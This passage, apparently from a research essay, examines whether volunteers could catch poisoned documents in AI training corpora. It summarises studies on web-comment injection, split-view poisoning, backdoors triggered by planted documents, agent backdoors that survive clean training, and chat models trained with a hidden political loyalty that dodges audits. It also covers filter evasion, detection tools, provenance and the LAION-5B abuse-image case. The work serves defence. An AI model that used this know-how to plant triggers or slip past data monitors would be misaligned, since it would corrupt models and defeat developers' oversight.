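Even a waiting period that caught every bad edit to Wikipedia would protect very little of a modern training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. About 97% come from Common Crawl. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its influence is greater than its share of documents, but most of the text comes from pages that Wikipedia's patrollers never see.

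Graf and colleagues studied reader comments, which let outsiders add text to other people's web pages. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. They replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of the pages, so they posted nothing online. About 72% of the test comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that the Dolma 3 builders use. At these rates, test text would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of documents.

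This estimate is probably high, because it counts every page with a comment section as open to outsiders and leaves out moderation by site owners. For a defender, it is more worrying that the filters hardly distinguished the test text from ordinary comments, 7.2% of which passed.

A waiting period would be much harder to run on crawled pages than on Wikipedia, where software can look up which edits trusted people have reverted. Carlini's team noted that a web crawl has no such people, and that a page can legitimately change by any amount. They tentatively suggested keeping only material that appears on many different websites. That may work for image-caption pairs, but for text it would throw out most original writing.

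A rough substitute for a waiting period would be to compare each page with its copy in a later crawl and drop any text that had disappeared. This would remove spam that site owners had deleted, but it would also remove a lot of good text and would catch nothing on sites that nobody maintains.

### Images that change after listing

With many image datasets, waiting makes the problem worse. Their maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then an address may lead to a different image, sometimes because the domain name has expired and somebody else has registered it.

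Carlini's team called the deliberate use of this gap *split-view poisoning*, since the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address. They searched two datasets, Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, and found no evidence of it. They checked only some of the changed sites in LAION-400M, so they could have missed a small attack there. Old lists do stay in use, though, as the team recorded more than 800 downloads of the datasets over six months.

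Their remedy was a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file, however small, changes the fingerprint. The maintainers would publish a hash for each image next to its address, and the download software would recalculate it and discard any image that didn't match.

The team had the original 2018 images from Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could measure how many images this check would discard. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Sites often resize or re-encode their images, so most of the changes to the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. The check would still discard all 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online, to guard against an attack that the team had found no sign of.

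A *perceptual hash*, which changes little when an image is slightly altered, would keep more of the dataset. But attackers can craft an image to match one, so the team didn't consider it a real defence. Even an exact match shows only that the image is the one the maintainers listed, so it gives no protection if that image was already bad.

### Who has adopted these defences

Carlini's team contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study. Six now come with SHA-256 cryptographic hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets.

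Adoption of hashes has otherwise been patchy. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the team's paper first came out, had none. LAION-400M's hashes are optional because, as the team put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." Publishing hashes also isn't enough by itself. Two older face datasets already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

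Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt the software that produces its dumps, but its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as meeting reliability targets and retiring the old system. In January 2026 the Foundation decided to publish the new exports and cut the schedule to once a month (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Fewer releases give an attacker fewer opportunities, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the newest release for longer. The old system still produces the combined file of current articles, which some volunteers' tools depend on.

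Each export in the new system comes with a list of SHA-256 hashes for its files, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check these hashes to confirm that a download is intact, but they can't use them to tell whether the articles contained bad edits when the software copied them.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes other checks, run daily and monthly, that compare the stored page versions with the wiki's own database to find any that are missing or don't match. A vandalised page would pass these checks as long as the software had copied it accurately. None of these engineering records mentions a random order or a review delay.

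*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners, covers risks to data throughout the life of an AI system. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, reported that it describes both split-view and frontrunning poisoning, with Wikipedia's snapshots as an example.

At least one open corpus, the Common Pile, uses the newest edits instead of waiting. For the Wikimedia portion of this collection of openly licensed text, the builders used dumps from March 2025 and took only the most recent version of each page, according to the *wikimedia_filtered* description on Hugging Face. Patrollers have had the least time to check that version.

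A builder could run a hold without the Foundation's help, because the new exports include one with the full history of each page. The builder would choose a cut-off date, say a month before the export, and take each page as it stood then. If a trusted editor reverted that version's latest edit during the following month, the builder would use the restored version instead. The full history is a much larger download, and the builder would have to decide whose reverts to trust. But volunteers would have no extra work, because the reverts are already in the history.

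## Can volunteers review a corpus that nobody reads?

Volunteers can't read enough of a web corpus to catch a small attack by chance. They could still help if something narrowed the search first, such as a suspicious source, a group of similar pages or a complaint. A hold period works on Wikipedia because patrollers are already checking the live site for other reasons. Nobody patrols the crawled pages that fill most of a corpus, so a builder who wants them reviewed has to decide where reviewers should look.

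### Changes and whole documents

Someone reviewing FineWeb would have to look at a whole document, whereas a Wikipedia patroller looks at a few altered lines. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's description page for the dataset, each record contains the document's text, web address, crawl date, and automatic measurements such as length, but no author or editing history.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) put FineWeb at 24.5 billion documents in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which describes a family of open Japanese models. The corpus has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, so an average document has about 750 tokens, or perhaps 550 words, and would take over two minutes to read properly.

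People and bots make about five edits a second across all the Wikipedias, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 150 people working at any given moment could spend 30 seconds on every edit. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages collected between 2 and 18 June. That is nearly 1,500 pages a second, and spending 30 seconds on each would take more than 40,000 people working at any given moment.

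Builders throw most of those pages away, so it is fairer to count what they keep. Each of the six monthly snapshots that Hugging Face added to FineWeb for the first half of 2025 has between 150 and 205 billion tokens. At the average document length, that is 200 to 270 million documents a month, or 15 to 20 times the number of edits Wikipedia gets.

Reviewers could sometimes get something like a diff by comparing a page with an older copy, though nobody checked the older copy either. In June, Common Crawl visited 479 million addresses for the first time, which leaves about three-quarters of the pages in that crawl with a copy in an earlier one.

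Wikipedia also gets about 6,000 views a second, or 1,200 for every edit, while hardly anyone browses a training corpus.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents an attacker planted mattered much more than the percentage of the training data they made up. Earlier research mostly described attacks by that percentage, and assumed that attackers had to plant more documents in a larger corpus. If they did, the size of a corpus would matter less.

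The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models mostly got more text, with a standard amount of 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

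The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so adding clean text did not weaken their effect.

The team got a similar result with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended far more on the number of planted examples than on whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Fine-tuning datasets are therefore vulnerable too, although some are small enough for people to read in full.

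Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more documents. The largest model was small by current standards. The Dolma 3 training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the largest training set in the experiment, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough there. More training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

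### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that survival in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, mixed with planted documents that taught the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work on a computer's command line.

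The backdoor survived the clean training. In the strongest version, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for about 92% of the test requests that contained the trigger. The figure was 52% for the mid-sized model and 13% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect anything.

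The planted text in this attack made up 0.1% of the corpus, which works out from the team's figures to about half a million documents, far more than 250. When the team cut the number to 2,500 and used a rarer kind of trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The experiment shows that clean training afterwards can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but not that a few hundred documents could take control of an agent.

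Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack worked better with each increase in model size. But when Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after clean fine-tuning, and their two largest kept less than 15%. Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and learning a preference differs from learning a command, so the effect of size remains unsettled.

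### What a random sample would find

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion. A document drawn at random then has a 1 in 4 million chance of being planted. Even if reviewers would recognise a planted document on sight, which is doubtful, they would have to read about 12 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 50 people.

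The table applies the same calculation to two larger, real corpora, FineWeb and Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* gives counts for both Dolma 3's filtered pool and the smaller mix used in training.

| Corpus | Documents | Sample for a 95% chance of one find | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 billion | 12 million | 100,000 |
| Dolma 3 training mix | 3.87 billion | 46 million | 390,000 |
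| Dolma 3 filtered pool | 9.97 billion | 120 million | 1 million |
| FineWeb | 24.5 billion | 290 million | 2.4 million |

The sample is always about 1.2% of the corpus, because the number of planted documents stays at 250. If reviewers recognised only half of the planted documents they saw, they would need a sample twice as large.

Finding one poisoned document leaves the other 249 in the corpus. The simple backdoor failed with 100 documents, so removing 150 might be enough to stop it. Reviewers reading at random would have to read 60% of the corpus to find that many, which would take 5 million hours for a billion documents. But finding even one helps, because software can then search the whole corpus for the same phrase or similar text.

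Random sampling works much better for common problems. Half a million planted documents, as in the strongest agent experiment, would be about one in 260 documents in a corpus of that size. A random sample of 800 would very probably include one, and one volunteer could skim that many in a day. A few thousand random pages would also give a good estimate of how much of a corpus is spam or pornography. Volunteers could do this for each release.

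### Narrowing the search

Reviewers can save a lot of time by starting with documents that show even a crude warning sign of being bad. As an invented example, suppose a sign appears in 1% of a billion documents, including 200 of the 250 planted ones. Reviewers would then need to read about 150,000 of the documents with the sign for a 95% chance of finding a planted one, which would take 1,250 hours instead of 100,000.

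Volunteers could look for such a sign in the site a page came from. The June 2026 crawl covered 33.6 million registered domains, averaging about 60 pages each, and a single decision about a domain can cover every page from it in every snapshot. Hugging Face removed specific domains from FineWeb in January 2025 after a legal demand. Volunteers could look first at sites that recently changed owner or suddenly produced a lot of text. This wouldn't help against somebody who had added text to a respected site, since few builders would want to drop the whole site.

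Reviewers can also work through groups of similar documents. The Dolma 3 builders used software to sort their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, making 480 groups of about 20 million pages each. Nobody could read a whole group, but a nurse could sample health pages and a lawyer legal ones. Smaller groups of closely matching texts would be more useful for finding an attack, because the model has to learn the same thing from all the planted documents. But Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their planted documents, which would scatter them across groups sorted by topic.

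Reports from users take even less work to handle, because reviewers can search for the reported address or phrase however large the corpus is. Hugging Face's removal form for personal details already works this way. People who use the finished models could report strange answers the same way, but they would rarely be able to report a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

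Software can also score every document in a corpus, which people can't. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 450,000 ratings of educational value from a larger language model, then used 128 AI chips to score all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents in about a day and a half. Volunteers could produce 450,000 ratings in about 3,750 hours, and a classifier trained on those ratings could then score a whole corpus, most of which nobody would have read.

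Poison would be much harder to classify than educational value, because there are few known examples to learn from. A classifier that wrongly flagged one good page in a thousand would flag 24.5 million FineWeb pages. Even if it also caught all 250 planted documents, reviewers would find only one in every 98,000 pages they checked. But the builders could delete the flagged pages without checking them and lose a thousandth of the corpus.

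People would still need to check what kinds of pages the classifier was deleting. Hugging Face avoided toxicity classifiers for FineWeb because they tend to remove too much text in certain dialects and about certain social groups. Volunteers who know those communities could review a sample of the deletions and flag mistakes.

Missed documents are a bigger worry. If up to 100 planted documents do no harm, the classifier has to catch 60% of an attacker's documents when there are 250 and 96% when there are 2,500. Hu and colleagues concluded that filters would need to catch nearly everything, and recommended also checking an agent's commands before they run.

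The Dolma 3 builders have already combined human rules with automatic review, though to protect privacy, not to catch poisoned data. They needed to find the academic and other PDFs that contained personal information a model shouldn't learn. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Human annotators identified the unsuitable types of document, and language models then applied those distinctions to about 156 million PDFs and removed 4.9% of them. Volunteers could do the annotators' part, which wouldn't grow if the collection doubled.

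### Comments on other people's websites

Reader comments are the best-studied example of a source that deserves a closer look. Graf and colleagues estimated that planted comments could reach a filtered corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page has comments, that a comment survives the conversion to plain text, and that the page passes the corpus builder's filters. In the last stage, rules on things such as length and repetition let 28.8% of pages through, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. These filters removed most of the pages, but for reasons that have little to do with poison. The filters keep or remove whole pages, so a planted comment on a good English article will usually get through with the article.

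The team compared this 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 documents, but the comment figure is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left after filtering. Only about 15% of Dolma 3's crawled documents passed the rules and the English filter, so 0.13% of crawled pages would be closer to 1% of what remained.

The 0.13% estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that somebody planted a comment on every page that had comments. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them from people without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. The true figure for a determined attacker is probably between the two, since many sites let anybody open an account.

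Comments are also short. The team's test comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues planted in their experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with a planted comment would have the same effect as those 250 planted documents.

The estimate suggests that moderating the original websites would be more effective than moderating the corpus. At the 0.13% rate, someone would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the corpus. That many posts would be much easier to notice on the websites, where moderators can see who posted, when, and whether the same account has posted elsewhere on the site. In the corpus, reviewers would have to find 250 pages among billions without any of that information.

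Website moderators also have an advantage over Wikipedia's patrollers because they can hold a comment until somebody approves it. Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect more pages than any team of dataset reviewers. But deleting a comment after the crawl is too late, and many old sites have no moderator.

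Corpus builders could protect themselves by removing comments when they extract the text. That requires no volunteers, but it throws out useful discussions. Graf and colleagues propose gentler options, including applying separate filters to comments and treating pages with open comment forms as riskier.

A builder could also ask volunteers to review only the comments that survive filtering. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026, and 0.13% of them is about 2.8 million. Over a month, that is about one page a second, well below the rate of Wikipedia edits. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would still take 23,000 hours, and few people would choose to do that work unpaid. Reviewers could ignore automatically placed advertisements, because the crawler copies a page before they load. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots.

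Some builders now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues rewrote pages that contained planted text. Strings of random characters survived in only about 1% of the pages, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%. Those claims were written in ordinary sentences, so the filters and the rewriting were less likely to remove them.

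## Can a reviewer recognise a poisoned example?

Reviewers can recognise some poisoned examples just by reading them. More carefully made ones look like ordinary data, and in the few tests that exist, most people failed to spot them. Any estimate of how many pages volunteers would have to read therefore depends on the kind of poison they are looking for.

### Visible and hidden poison

Visible poison is material that looks wrong to anyone who sees it, such as a string of gibberish in the middle of an article, a chat in which the assistant encourages violence, or a photo of a dog labelled "cat". The 250 planted documents that made models produce gibberish would probably have looked odd to a reader.

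A reviewer can't recognise hidden poison from a single example, because each example looks ordinary and the effect comes from many of them together. An attacker may alter an image too slightly for anyone to see and leave its correct label in place, which researchers call a *clean-label* attack. In text, the planted examples may be plain sentences with no obvious connection to the behaviour they produce in the model.

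Wikipedia's patrollers are good at noticing things that are out of place, and that skill should carry over well to visible poison. It doesn't help with hidden poison, where nothing is out of place and the example may contain nothing false. Even hoaxes are easier to catch, because a hoax makes a false claim that somebody can check. Paid raters could pick hoaxes out of pairs somewhat better than chance.

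### Tests on people

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, told 20 people what backdoor triggers usually look like. For each of three datasets, they then showed them 200 groups of five images and asked them to pick the one altered image in each group. The participants picked the wrong image 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% expected from random guessing. Higher resolution made little difference, with an error rate of 80.8% for a dataset of very small images, and 80.4% and 79.5% for two datasets with higher resolution.

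If every participant judged every group, the study collected 12,000 choices, which is enough to detect even a slight ability to spot the bad image. Participants also had an easier job than a real reviewer, since they knew that exactly one image in five was bad. But the researchers were testing an attack they had designed to be invisible, so cruder attacks might be easier to see.

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports an earlier test that covered more attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *SAGE*, a paper about a tool for cleaning image datasets. Forty-eight professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had correct labels, a result Han and colleagues describe as close to chance.

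Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) ran a very small pilot with text in *SteganoBackdoor*. They put one poisoned sentence among 99 ordinary ones from a standard dataset for classifying sentences as positive or negative. Six PhD students in machine learning, who had read the paper and knew the dataset, looked for poisoned sentences. They had no time limit and weren't told whether there were any. Two of them found it. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusions, because the test was so small and one sentence in a hundred is far more poison than a real dataset would have.

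The students also couldn't see the labels. A reviewer of a real dataset could, and may spot the poison from a positive label on a gloomy sentence. But volunteers wouldn't have read a paper about the exact attack they were facing, and they would have to stay alert through thousands of harmless pages.

The image results are stronger, and they count against the idea that having many reviewers will catch poisoned examples. If each reviewer does no better than chance, adding reviewers or taking a vote among them doesn't help.

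### Software in place of the bots

Detectors have few known poisoned examples to learn from, so most look for examples that differ from the rest of the dataset in measurable ways that a person can't see.

The most impressive result is for captioned images. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted backdoor images in Conceptual Captions 3M and trained a model to match the images with their captions. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images are close together. The planted images share a trigger that the model learns very strongly, so it places them far from the other images.

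The researchers took random batches of images and measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbours, compared with how far those neighbours were from theirs. This works because poisoned images are rare. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, in which case all its neighbours are clean and far away.

With one type of model, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time, and for most attacks more than 99% of the time. Checking the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs). A second type of model did much worse on clean-label poison, at about 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Huang and colleagues suggest that builders use the first type to clean the data and then train whatever model they like.

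The 15 minutes don't include training the first model on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours. The researchers also had only 2.3 million of the dataset's image-caption pairs, because many links had expired.

Even a near-perfect ranking means throwing out a lot of good data. In the simplest attack, poison made up 0.01% of the dataset, or about 230 images. Removing the top 1% of the ranking stopped the attack, but that meant discarding 23,000 images, about 100 for every poisoned one. Other attacks required removing 5%. A builder can probably accept this loss, since the team removed 10% of the dataset with little effect on the model's ordinary performance.

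Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on the original dataset, without any planted images, and looked through the top of the ranking themselves. They found placeholders for images no longer available, and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They think the cake pictures were an accident, and a reviewer who came across one would just see a cake. But the model had learned a pattern from them. When the team added that pattern to unrelated test images, their own model misclassified 92% of them. A similar pattern caused a publicly released model to make mistakes 99% of the time.

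Volunteers could usefully do this sort of work. The software picked out a group of images from millions, and people saw what the group had in common. Experiments on trained models provided the final confirmation, because looking more closely at the cake images wouldn't have settled the question.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use existing public models to find poisoned examples, so they don't have to train a model on the suspect data. Their tool compares each image and its text with the rest of the dataset, checking, for example, whether similar images have similar captions and whether the same phrase keeps turning up. It then removes the examples that rank as suspicious on several measures at once. Over 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the other filters they compared removed 46.9% of the poisoned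 examples and 23% of the clean ones.

Li and colleagues are frank about where the tool fails:

- In one case it removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still worked 94% of the time, no less than before. The remaining 9% was enough.
- When they varied the amount of poison in another attack, the tool missed it at every rate they tried below 5%.
- Attackers who know how the tool works can disguise their examples. One disguise cut the share of poison it found to 13%. Another cut it to 1%, but also made the attack much weaker, so that it worked only 8% of the time against an undefended model instead of 87%.
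- On data with no poison at all, the tool still removed 5–10% of the examples from a single source, and 20% when the data came from several sources.

Of these, the removal of good examples would matter most to a volunteer project. Wikipedia's editors would hardly put up with a bot that reverted one good edit in ten. People who donate examples to a fine-tuning dataset will notice when theirs are removed, unlike the owner of a crawled web page. Li and colleagues warn that removing an example doesn't prove that its contributor meant any harm.

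SAGE, the tool that Han and colleagues built, relies on a small amount of human checking at the start. In the main tests it began with 22 images that an expert had already checked, 20 clean and two poisoned. It then scored every other image by how closely it resembled each of the 22. In a dataset of 50,000 small images, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned ones in each test of one family of attacks. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these made up about 1% of the dataset or less. On a harder dataset it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

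Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and not against attackers trying to evade it. They also assume that the expert is always right. Somebody has to find the first two poisoned images, and the annotators missed 86% of them, which suggests that volunteers can't do this by browsing. The first two are more likely to come from an investigation after a known attack.

Volunteers would also struggle to supply a trusted set of clean examples, which most other defences against poisoning need. Han and colleagues cite a test in which five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* therefore proposes using software to choose the clean set, and reports that its method can do this within minutes for about 5% of a dataset.

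### Reading chats with a language model

Language models can also read the examples, as a person would. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained chat models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. They mixed the poisoned chats with ordinary ones in different proportions, then asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random chats from each mix on how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

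| Share of chats that were poisoned | Chats rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger measured how many of the flagged chats were poisoned, but not how many poisoned chats the monitor missed. Samples of 100 chats from the three mixes should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned chats. It also flagged two clean chats in each sample, or roughly 2%.

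These numbers are tiny, but they give a rough idea of how volunteers could use such a monitor. Suppose 100 chats in a dataset of 100,000 are poisoned. At these rates, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned chats and 2,000 clean ones. Volunteers could read these in about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, and they would very likely recognise a chat that encourages political violence. Once they had found the 40, they would know what to search for in the rest of the dataset.

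Checking the data also worked much better than questioning the finished model. The researchers' scripted questions uncovered nothing in the trained models unless the questioner already knew which politician to ask about. But the poison in this experiment was visible, and Lamerton and Roger expect that subtler training data could evade a monitor entirely.

Other research supports that expectation. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned fine-tuning sets survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that even the best filter missed most of the poisoned examples in crowdsourced fine-tuning data.

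### Judging the source instead of the text

If reviewers can't tell from the text whether an example is poisoned, they can look at who supplied it and what else came from the same source. That requires *provenance*, a record of where data came from and who supplied or changed it. Wikipedia has very good provenance, which is useful even without the text.

In *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism via Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Revision Metadata*, West, Kannan and Lee (2010) built a detector that used only an edit's metadata, such as its time, author, article and comment, and ignored the content of the edit. They found known vandalism by searching for uses of rollback, a button that lets trusted users undo a blatantly bad edit with one click. This gave them 5.7 million bad edits to compare with the rest.

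Among registered users, the typical bad edit came less than two hours after the user's first edit, while the typical edit overall came more than two years after. Comments on bad edits averaged 18 characters, against 42 for other edits. People without accounts made 85% of the bad edits but only 29% of the others.

West and colleagues also gave each author, article, topic and country a reputation based on past bad edits, and the weight of each bad edit halved every ten days. If an article had no history, they could use its topic's reputation instead. For example, a new page about an election candidate would look risky if vandals had been attacking pages about the other candidates.

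The researchers tested the detector on edits by people without accounts. There were 1.3 million of these in October 2009, and trusted users had rolled back 128,000. The detector flagged 237,000 edits, including half of those that had been rolled back. They then manually checked 1,000 flagged edits that had not been rolled back and found that about 30% were vandalism too. On that basis, 49% of all flagged edits were bad. The researchers estimated the detector's accuracy at 85%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about the same, because most edits are fine.

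A detector that is right half the time can't revert edits by itself, and West and colleagues proposed using it to direct people to suspicious edits. During their tests they confirmed over 5,000 cases of vandalism that rollback had missed. The program that spotted hoaxes also relied partly on the author's record. Metadata is also harder to fake because, as West and colleagues point out, it is easier to change what an edit says than where it comes from.

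### What a dataset would have to record

Some of these signals have an obvious equivalent in training data, particularly where people contribute examples directly.

| Signal on Wikipedia | Equivalent for a crawled corpus | Equivalent for a contributed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the author's account | How long the site has appeared in the crawls | Age of the contributor's account |
| The author's past offences | Earlier removals from the same site | Earlier removals of the contributor's examples |
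| Past offences on the article or topic | Earlier removals among similar pages | Earlier removals for the same kind of task |
| Comment explaining the edit | None | Note on where the example came from |
| Time of the edit | Weak, because the crawl date isn't the writing date | Time of submission |

FineWeb's builders could use its page addresses and crawl dates to estimate how long a site has existed, but not to identify who wrote the comments under a page. A corpus would have to mark comments separately from the main text before anyone could treat them as coming from a different source.

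The two rows about past removals depend on a log of what reviewers have taken out, when and why. The log needs the reason because a site that reviewers dropped for bad writing is less suspect than one they dropped for planted text. West's detector had an excellent log, since trusted users typically rolled back a bad edit within about 80 seconds and each rollback updated the editor's reputation. If reviewers of a dataset find almost nothing, the log stays nearly empty and every source looks equally good.

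Provenance is most valuable after somebody has found a poisoned example. Reviewers can then pull everything from the same account or site without having to recognise the other poisoned examples, which may share no phrase to search for. This fails if the attacker has spread the examples over many accounts or sites, but that takes more work and leaves more accounts for somebody to notice.

The record of who contributed each example also has to be kept when data is copied. If a merged fine-tuning dataset lists only the name of each original collection, reviewers can no longer trace an example to a person. An honest contributor may also unknowingly submit poisoned text from a website or another model, and their good reputation would then make it look safer than it is.

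Some of the signals used to detect vandalism on Wikipedia would be a bad way to filter training data. West and colleagues found that an edit from Australia was about four times as likely to be vandalism as one from Italy, which helped their detector choose edits for people to check. If a dataset used country to decide what to remove, it would lose honest material from some places, possibly including text in languages that already have little online. Contributors' locations and account histories are also personal information. A project could keep them private and publish only a made-up identifier for each person, which would still let outsiders see that 300 examples came from the same account.

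Reviewers would need a different rule for acting on these signals. On Wikipedia, a suspicious account leads a patroller to an edit, and the patroller can then see whether it is bad. Reviewers can't tell whether an example contains hidden poison by looking at it, so they would have to decide whether to drop a source on suspicion alone. Dropping one website among millions would matter little, but dropping a volunteer who has contributed a tenth of a small dataset would matter much more.

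## Can volunteers deal with illegal material?

Volunteers shouldn't search a dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing it is a crime in most countries, and viewing it can harm the viewer. Software can find images that specialists have already identified, and a few authorised organisations can examine the rest. Volunteers can do much more about personal data and copyright, because they may lawfully look at the material people complain about.

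### LAION-5B

The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled it from Common Crawl and released it in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images, but some people suspected that it had missed a few. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, LAION's leaders knew of the risk as early as 2021. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, as Axios reported in *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Nobody had worked out how many there were. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that people had no legal right to search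 for such images, so the evidence remained anecdotal.

Thiel's team began work in September 2023, after someone who had failed to get action on the problem contacted them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how they combined several methods, none of which required the researchers to view the images. They first sent the addresses of the images most likely to be illegal to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares it with known CSAM. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff could lawfully view them. Software then found images similar to the confirmed ones, which gave the team hundreds of thousands more to check.

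The team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, to look for images that weren't on any list, and C3P checked the top results too. Finally, the team compared image fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of CSAM.

PhotoDNA accepted only five requests a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. The team examined 32 million entries, about half a percent of the total, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found, partly because about 30% of the links they checked were already dead.

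LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. By then the dataset had been public for well over a year. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press with one day's notice, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since people could keep downloading the list during that time, but Stanford had reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P.

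### What the law allows

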